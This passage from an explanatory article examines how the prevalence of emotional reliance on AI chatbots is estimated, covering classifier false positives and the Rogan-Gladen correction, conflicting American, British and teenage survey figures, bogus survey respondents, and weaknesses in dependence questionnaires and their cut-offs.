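| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640,000 | 799,200 | 1,439,200 |
| Not flagged | 160,000 | 798,400,800 | 798,560,800 |
| Total | 800,000 | 799,200,000 | 800,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.44 million people, and only 44% of them are reliant. It wrongly flags only one non-reliant user in a thousand, but non-reliant users outnumber reliant ones by almost a thousand to one. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

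If we know the error rates, we can correct for them. The share of users who are flagged is made up of the reliant users whom the classifier catches and the others whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

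In the example, the flagged share is 0.1799%, so the formula gives (0.001799 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001, the 0.1% we started with.

Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users its classifier flagged. The table shows what that figure would imply about 800 million users under different error rates.

| Specificity | If sensitivity is 80% | If sensitivity is 20% |
|---|---|---|
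| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.06%, or 500,000 people | 0.25%, or 2 million |
| 99.99% | 0.18%, or 1.4 million | 0.70%, or 5.6 million |

With a specificity of 99.85%, the classifier would flag 0.15% of users even if none were attached to ChatGPT. Its specificity can't be much lower, because false positives alone would then exceed the observed 0.15%. So the true number of cases could be anywhere from zero to several million, depending on where the specificity falls between 99.85% and 100%.

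A small test can't measure specificity that precisely. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 50 people who aren't reliant, its true rate of false alarms could still be almost 6%. It would have to classify about 3,000 such people without a mistake before we could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%. So Anthropic's tests on 50 and 100 conversations are adequate for common categories but too small to support figures like one in 2,500.

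There is some evidence that OpenAI's flags aren't entirely random. The average user sends 26 messages a week, so if the classifier flagged 0.03% of messages at random, it would flag nearly 0.8% of users each week. OpenAI reports 0.15%, so the flagged messages must be concentrated among fewer people, unless the company counts a user only after several flagged messages. But mistakes can also be concentrated among a few people. For example, a novelist drafting love letters to a robot might set off the classifier many times in a week.

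The easiest way to find out would be for people to review a random sample of the users the classifier flagged. If 44% of them were true cases, OpenAI could multiply the flagged share by 0.44 to remove the false positives, without estimating specificity. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, there are 160,000 of them among almost 800 million unflagged users, or one in 5,000, so reviewers would have to look through the chats of about half a million people to find a hundred.

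### Reliance that never shows in the text

Even a classifier that interpreted every message perfectly would miss some reliant people, because much of what makes a person reliant happens away from the chatbot. The student who missed lectures, for example, might write to ChatGPT about an annoying flatmate and what to cook. She has no reason to mention the lectures or the friends she no longer calls, and without them her conversations look much like those of someone who just enjoys a chat before bed.

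Distress at losing access is especially hard to see in chat logs, because people can't tell a chatbot they are upset while it is down. They would have to mention it afterwards, or complain about a message limit before reaching it. One of Phang and colleagues' classifiers covers this kind of distress, as does Anthropic's scale for reliance. In their survey, Phang and colleagues asked people whether they would be upset to lose access for a while.

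Other signs are spread over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and warn that some conclusions require seeing several from the same user. A man who asks Claude for reassurance in a new chat every evening would have about 30 conversations a month, and each might correctly be rated "none". If someone divides their evenings between ChatGPT and a companion app, each company has only part of the evidence.

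The rules that prevent false positives also hide some real cases. Phang and colleagues instructed their classifiers to ignore stories that users wanted help writing, and allowed them to answer "no" when a message was very short. Anthropic removed non-interactive fiction from its 2025 study. These rules are sensible, since otherwise people writing romance novels would be mistaken for people attached to a chatbot. But some people conduct their relationship with a chatbot through a story they write together, and a classifier may discard the conversations that matter most to them.

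Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users are emotionally reliant, and that 15% of those reliant users write something that reveals it in any one week. A classifier that made no mistakes about the text would then flag 0.15% of weekly users. With ChatGPT's user numbers from October 2025, 8 million people would be reliant and OpenAI would count 1.2 million of them.

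## Why do surveys give answers from 4% to 72%?

Surveys can ask about things that chat logs leave out, such as whether a person has stopped calling friends or would struggle without the chatbot. But they depend on people understanding the questions and answering honestly. Published results range from the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship to the 72% of American teenagers who have tried an AI companion. Most of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked, though teenagers and adults also behave differently.

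### Two American surveys that mostly agree

Pew's figures of 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship date from February 2026. Elon's figure of 27% for AI companion users dates from May. Someone who saw only the headlines might think companionship use had grown almost sevenfold in three months.

Pew recruits its probability panel by mail from a random sample of home addresses. Almost every adult has some chance of selection, and nobody can join without an invitation. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the full results for 5,119 adults. Those who use chatbots answered yes or no to each of several possible uses.

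The Elon survey used an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to take surveys, often for small rewards. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users and kept 4,031 whose gender, age, race and education matched the population's. YouGov showed AI users a list of purposes and asked them to tick every one they had used AI for in the past six months. Seven counted as companion use, and 1,000 people ticked at least one of these. After weighting, they made up 27% of the sample.

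The survey also gives the share of those 1,000 people who ticked each purpose. Multiplying that share by 27% converts it to a share of all internet-using adults, which we can compare with the result from Pew's closest question.

| Use of AI | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of internet-using adults | Closest Pew figure, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25%, for fun or entertainment |
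| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% | 10%, for emotional support or advice |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% | None |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% | None |
| When feeling lonely | 20% | 5% | 4%, for companionship |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% | None |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% | None |

The two surveys almost agree on personal advice and loneliness, though the match on advice is partly luck. Pew's question about "emotional support or advice" could also cover people who discuss their feelings with AI, whom the Elon survey counts separately. Together, the people who seek personal advice and those who discuss their feelings make up between 10% and 19% of internet-using adults, depending on how many ticked both.

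If Pew had counted everyone who uses chatbots for fun, support or companionship, its total would have been at least 25%, the share of adults who use them for fun. It could have been as high as 39% if no one had said yes to more than one of the three. Elon's 27% falls within that range, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

Two smaller differences remain. Elon's percentages leave out adults who don't use the internet. If one adult in twenty is offline, 27% of internet users is a little under 26% of all adults, so this exclusion makes little difference. Pew also asked whether people "ever" use chatbots for a purpose, while Elon asked about the past six months, which may be one reason Elon's figure for entertainment is lower.

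The published percentages don't show how many of the 27% used AI only for entertainment. At most 62% of the group did, because the other 38% had asked for personal advice, another of the seven uses listed. Many of those who used it only for entertainment are probably light users. Among companion users who talk to AI only a few times a year, 76% had used it for entertainment and 4% to discuss their feelings.

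Such a broad definition can also mislead us about who turns to AI for comfort. In the Elon survey, 30% of men and 24% of women counted as companion users. But female companion users were more likely than male ones to have asked AI for personal advice, so about 10% of both male and female internet users had done so. Most of the gap comes from entertainment, which 22% of men and 14% of women used AI for, although men were also somewhat more likely to use AI when lonely.

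### Answers closer to reliance

In Elon's survey, 24% of companion users, or about 6.5% of internet-using adults, said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. On a separate question, 11% of companion users, or about 3% of internet-using adults, said they would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family.

These answers are closer to emotional reliance than any count of uses, but neither establishes it. People can miss something a lot and still manage well without it. As one would expect, the answers vary with how often people use AI. Among companion users, 44% of those who talk to AI daily say they would miss it a lot, compared with 6% of those who use it a few times a year.

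The preference for AI over friends and family is harder to interpret. Among companion users, 23% of the least sociable had this preference, compared with 4% of the most sociable. Some of the less sociable users may have withdrawn from their friends because of AI, but others will have had few friends to begin with, and a single survey can't distinguish between them.

Pew Research Center found that 15% of chatbot users thought using chatbots hurt their relationships with other people, including 6% who thought it hurt them a lot. These groups make up about 7% and 3% of all adults. Another 13% of users thought chatbots helped their relationships, and 72% saw no effect. The question covered every kind of use, so a man whose wife resents the evenings he spends writing software with Claude could say that chatbots hurt his marriage, even if he has never told Claude anything personal.

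Suppose that everyone who would miss AI a lot finds it hard to do without, and that everyone who reported damage to their relationships was right about the cause. About 6.5% would then meet one condition for reliance and 7% another. But these figures come from different surveys, so the share of people who meet both conditions could be anywhere from zero to 6.5%. Finding out would require asking the same people both questions, as the longer dependence questionnaires are meant to do.

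### Britain, and people in distress

The two British surveys are harder to reconcile. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. About three quarters of those users did so less than once a week. The Institute's category also includes social interaction, so it may count friendly chats with no emotional need behind them.

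The Oxford Internet Institute's figure of 31% comes from a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, which Enock and Margetts (2026) describe in full in *Large Language Models in the UK*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. In that figure, regular users are people who use language models at least weekly, and support includes talking through problems or getting help with decisions.

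To turn this into a share of all adults, we need to know how many people use chatbots weekly. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 35% of the British public reported using language models at least weekly. Multiplying 31% by 35% gives about 11%, close to Pew's 10% for the United States. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because people who use a chatbot less than once a week may also ask it for support.

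It would have to be three times as high to match the AI Security Institute's 33%. In the Ipsos study, 58% of the public had ever used a language model. If 33% of adults had used one for emotional purposes in a single year, that would be 57% of everyone who had ever tried one. Yet only 31% of the regular users in the Oxford survey reported using them for support. People answering the Institute's question probably counted a lot of casual conversation, and perhaps products they don't think of as language models, such as smart speakers. The sample may also have included unusually keen users of AI.

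The Oxford sample also has a weakness, since 59% of its members had a university degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Graduates were more likely to use language models for practical tasks but not for social ones, so the surplus of graduates may have distorted the 31% figure less than you might expect. The sample could still be unusual in other ways, because people who answer online questionnaires for money may be lonelier than average or more comfortable with computers.

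Averages for the whole population also hide large differences between groups. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, November 2026) reported on a study in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. The study found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

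Most people who seek this kind of help may still not be severely distressed. If 10 of every 100 users were in severe distress and half of those sought help from AI, they would make up only 5 of the roughly 31 users seeking help. The higher rate among distressed users also doesn't show that AI caused their distress, because people in trouble look for help wherever they can find it. But it does suggest that a survey with few severely distressed respondents could miss many of the people for whom a chatbot matters most.

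### What teenagers count as a companion

The differences are even larger for teenagers. In Robb and Mann's survey for Common Sense Media, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one regularly, and 33% had used one for social purposes. A few months later, Pew surveyed the same age group for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

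The difference most likely comes from the phrase "AI companion". Common Sense Media explained the term in its questionnaire, but people often skim explanations, and a 14-year-old who talks to ChatGPT every day might reasonably think of it as a companion. Age and country can't explain the difference, because both surveys covered the same group. Timing could explain it only if teenagers were rapidly giving up chatbots in the middle of 2025.

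McClain and colleagues found that only 64% of teenagers used chatbots at all, so even if all of them had used an AI companion, the total would be below 72%. Some teenagers may have tried a companion once and no longer think of themselves as chatbot users, and the two samples will differ a little by chance. But it seems more likely that many of the 72% were thinking of homework help, a chatbot built into a social media app or a character in a game. In Pew's survey, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork and 47% for fun, so many teenagers had other experiences they could have counted.

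Common Sense Media's narrower figure, 33% for social purposes, is still higher than Pew's data would suggest. Pew's groups for emotional support and casual conversation would add up to 28% if no teenager were in both, but many probably were, which would make the true total lower. Common Sense Media's category includes activities Pew didn't ask about in the same way, such as role-play and practising conversation.

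Gallup surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and put companion use at 33%. Robb and Mann and the UK AI Security Institute also report 33%, but the match means little because each survey counts a different kind of use in a different group.

| Group | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers, Robb and Mann | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| US teenagers, Robb and Mann | Use one regularly | 52% |
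| US teenagers, Robb and Mann | Used one for social purposes | 33% |
| Ages 15 to 22 in 16 countries, Gallup | Companion use | 33% |
| US teenagers, McClain and colleagues | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| US teenagers, McClain and colleagues | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |

Pew's 12% is the better starting point for estimating how many American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, because Pew asked about a specific activity and used a probability panel. But it may be too low. The polling firm Ipsos recruited the teenagers through their parents, who were already on its panel, and teenagers who think a parent might see their answers have good reason to leave things out. Parents often don't know what their children do with chatbots. About half said their teenager used one, compared with 64% of the teenagers themselves.

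Young adults report more emotional-support use than teenagers. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share among the youngest adults at about 20%. Some of the difference could be growth, since that survey took place four months after the one of teenagers. Young adults also answered without their parents' involvement, which could have affected their answers. Or people may bring more problems to chatbots once they have rent, jobs and breakups to worry about.

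### How the wording changes the answer

The Elon survey contains an accidental experiment on wording, because it asked the same 1,000 people about similar behaviour in several ways.

| Behaviour | What respondents did | Share of companion users |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to AI when lonely | Ticked it on a list of uses in the past six months | 20% |
| Turning to AI when lonely | Ticked "feeling lonely or depressed" on a later list | 23% |
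| Turning to AI when lonely | Agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone | 38% |
| Talking to AI about feelings | Ticked it on a list of uses in the past six months | 32% |
| Talking to AI about feelings | Agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings | 50% |
| Talking to AI about feelings | Rated how helpful AI is for talking about their mental health | 74% |

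The share of internet-using adults could be 5% or 10% for loneliness, and anywhere from 9% to 20% for feelings. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, so differences between panels can't explain the gaps. The questions aren't identical, though, and only the first list set a six-month limit.

Asking people to tick uses from a list probably produces answers that are too low. Someone faced with eleven possible uses can tick the two or three that come to mind and move on, whereas Pew's format makes people consider each use in turn. The order of the options also matters, because inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

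Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce estimates that are too high. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes acquiescence bias, the tendency to give a positive answer when people have no opinion or find the question confusing. Much of the Elon survey uses this format, including the item on feeling emotionally connected to an AI tool. The total who agree also includes people who agree only "somewhat". In the Elon survey, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, but only 16% agreed strongly.

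The 74% is probably the least reliable figure in the table. The question asked how helpful AI is for talking about mental health, and anyone who didn't do this had to pick the last option, "I don't talk with AI about this topic". People who had never tried it could easily have chosen "not helpful" instead, and 9% of companion users chose that answer. Even without that 9%, about two thirds of companion users said AI had been at least slightly helpful, twice the share that ticked "discussing feelings" on the first list.

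Pew's wording is ambiguous in a different way. In "emotional support or advice", "advice" could mean emotional advice or advice of any kind. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to get a fixed-rate mortgage might say yes under the second reading. The same list included a separate item on medical advice, which may have encouraged people to think of advice in general. If one in five of those who said yes had used chatbots only for other kinds of advice, the share using them for emotional support would be 8% instead of 10%.

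### People who click without reading

Some people who take opt-in surveys don't try to answer truthfully. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. These respondents want to finish quickly and collect the reward, and they may say yes to a screening question because they expect it to qualify them for a longer survey that pays more.

The best-known example involves YouGov, which also conducted the Elon survey. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts a December 2023 poll by YouGov and *The Economist* that suggested one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. A month later, Pew Research Center asked its own probability panel the question with the same wording, and only 3% of adults under 30 agreed. In an earlier experiment with an opt-in sample, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

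Mercer tested the problem again in November 2024, with 11,114 opt-in respondents. He included four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use a social media platform that Pew had invented. In all, 18% failed at least one trap question.

Careless answers distort a survey's estimate most when the behaviour is rare, as a classifier's false positives do. If 5% of a sample answers carelessly and says yes to 80% of the questions, while everyone else answers truthfully, the survey would report a rate of about 4% for a behaviour that nobody has.

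| True share | Share the survey would report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 51.5% |

Careless answers would barely change a finding that half of adults use chatbots, but they would make a true rate of 1% appear five times as high. Estimates of emotional reliance are likely to fall in the upper rows of this table. Joke answers have the same effect, and a teenager who tells a pollster that he is married to his chatbot may be joking.

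Screening can increase the share of bogus respondents. The Elon survey asked its detailed questions only of the 1,000 people who had reported at least one companion use. If 3% of the original 4,031 respondents (about 120 people) were bogus and all of them had reported a qualifying use, they would make up 12% of the final group. If they then chose at random among the four available answers, a quarter of them would choose AI over friends and family, accounting for three of the 11 percentage points in that result.

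However, the survey contains evidence against contamination on that scale. One of the chatbots it listed was Doubao, which ByteDance makes mainly for users in China. Hardly any American adults would truthfully tick it, so it works rather like Mercer's invented platform. The share who ticked it was 0% after rounding. If 5% of the group had been ticking every box, about 5% would have claimed to use Doubao. This suggests that the survey had few of the people who say yes to everything and spoil many opt-in polls, though it doesn't rule out people who tick only a few boxes or answer other questions at random.

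Comparison with Pew also suggests that bogus answers didn't greatly inflate Elon's figures. If they had, Elon's figures should be well above Pew's, especially for rare uses, but they are about the same for advice, slightly higher for loneliness and lower for entertainment. Some errors may still have cancelled out, for example if the list format missed about as many real users as careless respondents added.

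The usual remedies for bogus respondents help only partly. YouGov matched its sample to the population by age, race and other characteristics, but matching can't detect a 50-year-old who claims to be 25. Mercer found that bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, so differences between age or ethnic groups in opt-in surveys deserve extra suspicion. The Elon survey found high companion use among adults under 30, at 36%, but that pattern is probably real because Pew's probability panel also found more emotional-support use among younger adults.

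Mercer measured yes-saying by counting the people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. They made up 7% of his sample at first. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this to 1%, and an automated screening service reduced it to 2% by flagging nearly half of the sample. After these removals, 5% to 7% of people still gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to open-ended questions. Checking names and addresses against voter records raised yes-saying to 12%, because the honest respondents were often the ones who declined to give their address.

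Probability panels largely avoid this problem, since nobody can join one just to collect rewards. In a 2023 comparison that Mercer describes, only 1% to 2% of their members said yes to ten or more of 16 questions, compared with 8% in opt-in samples. But people can decline to join a probability panel, and someone who has withdrawn from everyone except a chatbot may well ignore the invitation. Members can also misread a question or hide the truth.

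### People who would rather not say

Shame pushes the estimates down. A man who talks to a chatbot girlfriend every night may not admit it even in an anonymous survey, especially if he thinks other people find it pathetic. One respondent in the Elon survey called the idea of AI being anything personal "abhorrent". According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of companion users have told AI things they wouldn't tell other people, and presumably some of them wouldn't tell a pollster either.

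There is little direct evidence on how much people hide about their chatbot use. When Pew Research Center asked non-users why they avoided chatbots, only 3% gave fear of judgment as a major reason and 11% as a minor one. This suggests that using a chatbot carries little stigma, but people may still be reluctant to admit using one for company. And someone too embarrassed to report using chatbots might have told Pew that they didn't use them and blamed a lack of interest.

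If one in three people who use chatbots for companionship denied it, a true rate of 6% would appear as Pew's 4%, and if half denied it, the true rate would be 8%. People can also under-report without meaning to. A student who talks over every bad day with a chatbot may think of it as asking for advice or procrastinating, and truthfully answer no when a pollster asks about companionship. Careless answers mainly affect opt-in panels, but shame and misunderstanding affect every kind of survey, so Pew's figures for companionship could be too low.

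## Do dependence questionnaires measure dependence?

A poll question about loneliness or advice covers at most one of the three conditions for emotional reliance, so psychologists have written longer questionnaires, called scales. Respondents rate statements, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers add up or average the ratings. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven scales for chatbots or AI in general, each supported by only a few studies.

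### Where the statements come from

Most of these scales are adaptations of older ones. The Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9 in its nine-item version) was about dependence on a partner until researchers replaced the partner with a chatbot. This can produce odd statements, such as "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." A partner can become distant by staying out late and not calling, but it isn't clear how a chatbot would. Some respondents might think of a refused request and others of an outage, and many will probably disagree with the statement because it makes no sense to them.

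*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026), a study of adolescents, did the same with the craving items from a different scale for close relationships. Five experts judged the new wording clear and relevant. Their review was a useful check on the wording, but it can't show whether the teenagers who agree with a statement are dependent.

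Other scales come from research on technology addiction. The five-item AI Dependence Scale adapts symptoms of smartphone addiction, and a three-item scale adapts questions about the Chinese messaging app WeChat. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) draws on scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction for its 18-item Generative AI Addiction Scale. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, first tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, has 11 items on topics including absorption, procrastination and lost sleep. A scale for conversational AI has one item for each of six classic signs of addiction, including withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life.

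| Scale | Example | What else agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale | "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | The person's job requires one |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | The person is concentrating on something interesting |
| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | An essay is due tomorrow |
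| Six-item problematic use scale | "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" | The person's employer expects everyone to use generative AI (GAI) |
| Generative AI Addiction Scale | "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" | The person is exaggerating, or dreads doing the paperwork alone |

The example for the six-item scale comes from *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, which changed "conversational AI" to "generative AI" throughout. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* made the same change to an item about feeling an urge to use AI more and more. A programmer who has just discovered how much code an AI can write might strongly agree with that item.

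*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that scales built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is relying on a chatbot to get things done. Scales that measure strong emotional bonds avoid that problem, but the review found that they don't measure signs of dependence. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, some researchers have interpreted feeling uncomfortable or anxious without AI as evidence of a deeper emotional bond, though someone who needs the AI for work could feel the same way.

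Some scales combine emotional and practical dependence in one total score. Isbulan and colleagues' scale has one group of items about using AI to cope with stress and another about relying on it for intellectual or practical tasks. A student who can't write a paragraph without ChatGPT could get the same score as one who can't calm down without it.

Adding up the ratings also lets a high rating on one item make up for a low rating on another. On the six-item scale, with ratings from 1 to 5, a person who rates withdrawal and conflict 1 and the other four items 5 averages 3.7, while someone who rates every item 3 averages 3. The first person scores higher despite reporting hardly any discomfort when going without the AI and hardly any conflict with the rest of life. Emotional reliance, as defined here, requires all three conditions, and a total can't show whether someone meets them all.

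### What the usual tests establish

Researchers usually test a new scale in two ways. They check its internal consistency, meaning whether people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. They also use factor analysis to find groups of items that people answer in similar ways and see whether those groups match the intended topics. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did both with 19,484 Chinese school students, randomly splitting the sample to look for the groups in one half and confirm them in the other.

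These tests can expose a badly written scale, but a scale can pass them and still measure the wrong thing. Eleven statements about loving football would probably pass, without showing that anyone depends on football. In a chatbot questionnaire, the common factor behind the answers might be enthusiasm, heavy use or general unhappiness.

Vasiliu also warns of circular reasoning. If researchers take the symptoms of smartphone addiction, replace "smartphone" with "chatbot" and find people who report them, they haven't shown that chatbot addiction is a separate condition. They may have found people who use their phones compulsively, some of whom happen to be using chatbots at the moment.

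### How a score becomes a percentage

Estimating prevalence from total scores requires a cut-off, the score above which a person counts as a case. Many studies don't set one. *Dark Tetrad traits*, for instance, reports average ratings, which are enough to test whether problematic use is associated with certain personality traits.

Suppose 1,000 chatbot users complete a five-item scale, rating each item from 1 to 4, so totals run from 5 to 20. Sixty of them score exactly 15, many because they chose "agree" (a 3) for every item. Suppose also that we somehow know which 20 of the 1,000 are truly reliant.

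| Score | People with this score | Truly reliant among them | Share counted as cases if the cut-off is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less | 900 | 4 | |
| 14 | 20 | 1 | 10% |
| 15 | 60 | 6 | 8% |
| 16 | 10 | 4 | 2% |
| 17 or more | 10 | 5 | 1% |

If a score of 15 is enough, the prevalence is 8%. If it takes 16, the prevalence is 2%. Nobody's answers have changed.

The 2% equals the true share only because two errors happen to cancel out. Of the 20 people who score 16 or more, 11 aren't reliant, while 11 reliant people score too low to be counted. The cut-off of 15 identifies 15 of the 20 reliant people, but also counts 65 people who aren't reliant.

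To justify a cut-off, researchers need a way of identifying reliant people that doesn't depend on the scale, such as clinical interviews. They can then calculate the sensitivity and specificity at each score and choose the cut-off that suits their purpose. A school counsellor looking for students to talk to might prefer 15, because a few unnecessary conversations do little harm. Someone estimating prevalence can use either cut-off if the error rates are well known, because the correction used for classifiers also works for questionnaires.

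Researchers also need to check the cut-off on new people, since one chosen to fit a particular sample will usually perform worse on the next. They should check it in each population where they plan to use it, because 13-year-olds in China and office workers in Ohio may understand "I rely too much" differently.

Even a well-supported cut-off gives the prevalence only among the people surveyed. Demetrovics, Király and colleagues (2016) used a nationally representative sample of 5,005 adolescents to look for a statistical cut-off on an older questionnaire about problematic internet use (*Psychometric Properties of the Problematic Internet Use Questionnaire Short-Form (PIUQ-SF-6)*). Most published prevalence figures for AI dependence come from weaker samples.

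### Published figures

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe their cut-offs in unusual detail in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*. They aimed to recruit frequent users of AI and surveyed 241 students online, using a scale of 16 items rated from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They counted a total of 40 or more as at least a mild risk of addiction.

| Cut-off | Students counted | Share |
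|---|---|---|
| 40 or more, at least mild risk | 91 | 37.8% |
| 56 or more, at least moderate risk | 20 | 8.3% |
| 72 or more, severe risk | 0 | 0% |

A student can reach 40 by choosing 2 for eight items and 3 for the other eight, without going above the middle of the scale. The definition of AI also covered recommendation algorithms, so a student who can't stop scrolling through suggested videos could qualify without being dependent on a chatbot. The paper gives the range of the students' totals as 16 to 80, which conflicts with its finding that nobody reached 72.

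To test the cut-off of 40, Hu and colleagues used a program to sort the scores into two clusters. The midpoint between the clusters' centers was 42.2, which they took as support because it was close to 40. But the program was set to find two clusters, and it would have divided the students' heights into two as well. The midpoint shows roughly where the middle of the distribution lies, so it doesn't tell us where addiction begins.

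The students' reports of harm are somewhat better evidence. Those above the cut-off reported more damage to their studies, social lives, health, hobbies and mood than those below it, so the scores probably reflect something that matters. This doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place, because if harm rises steadily with the score, students above a cut-off of 35 or 50 would also report more harm than those below it. Hu and colleagues describe their thresholds as exploratory, not diagnostic, but people who quote the 38% can easily leave that out.

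Vasiliu also reports prevalence figures from two studies. In a study of Chinese adolescents with an average age of about 13, 17.1% were dependent on AI at first and 24.2% a semester later. That study used the five-item scale adapted from one for smartphone addiction. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 32.7% showed addictive patterns of use, and students with more severe addiction tended to have worse academic results.

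These percentages come from samples of students, and none of them is an estimate of emotional reliance. The Zimbabwean students' difficulties, for example, included weaker writing and critical thinking, which suggests that many were using AI for coursework. Such high figures may well accurately estimate how many students feel unable to study without AI, but we can't use them to estimate how many depend on it for comfort.

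### People who call themselves dependent

Researchers can also compare the scales with people's own accounts, as *Always Want to Use it for Everything* did in August 2026. The study surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they felt dependent on them. It then compared how this group and the other participants answered items from existing scales.

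| Statement | Possible ratings | Median, self-described dependent | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

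Users who described themselves as dependent gave higher ratings overall, but they still mostly disagreed with the questionnaire statements. The researchers conclude that the scales don't match how young adults experience dependence. In their own words, participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly and for everything, letting the chatbots do the thinking, and feeling their own skills fade.

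The mismatch is less of a problem for measuring emotional reliance than it seems, because only five of the 74 reported companionship-related reasons for using chatbots. If most of the others depended on chatbots for coursework, code and decisions, they were right to deny being emotionally dependent, and a low score for emotional dependence would be accurate.

More strangely, people who called themselves dependent mostly denied relying on chatbots too much. The questionnaire may have contributed to this by giving glasses as an example of something people can be "dependent" on. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as being like glasses could, without contradiction, feel dependent on it and deny relying on it too much.

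The medians also obscure differences between individuals. A median of 1 means that at least half of the group chose the lowest rating, but dozens of others could have chosen higher ones. One participant felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a big emotion such as anxiety. Another had noticed an unhealthy habit of using one for their mental and emotional health. Both sound much closer to emotional reliance than the typical member of the group, but a low median doesn't show whether the scales would identify them.

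### Separating reliance from harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, the November 2026 study of AI companions, uses transcripts instead of a questionnaire. It defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation, a much broader definition than the one used here. It doesn't treat such reliance as inherently a problem, and reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The study treats harm separately in order to examine how often overreliance and harm occur together.

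Five people read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, looking for 14 behaviors related to overreliance. At least one appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The readers found harm within or through the relationship in 12 conversations (10.5%), so at most one in six conversations with these behaviors also showed harm.

The 63.2% figure doesn't mean that 63% of companion users are overreliant. A conversation counted if it contained even one instance of one behavior, and people who agree to donate their chats may differ from those who refuse. The 10.5% figure may understate harm, since a transcript shows a lost friendship only if the user mentions it. Still, the difference between the two figures shows how much a prevalence estimate can depend on whether harm is part of the definition.

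### Is it an addiction, or an attachment?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the concept of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. According to Vasiliu, critics of the concept see no convincing evidence of impaired control, distress or harm to daily functioning, and worry about treating ordinary behavior as an illness. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) also finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

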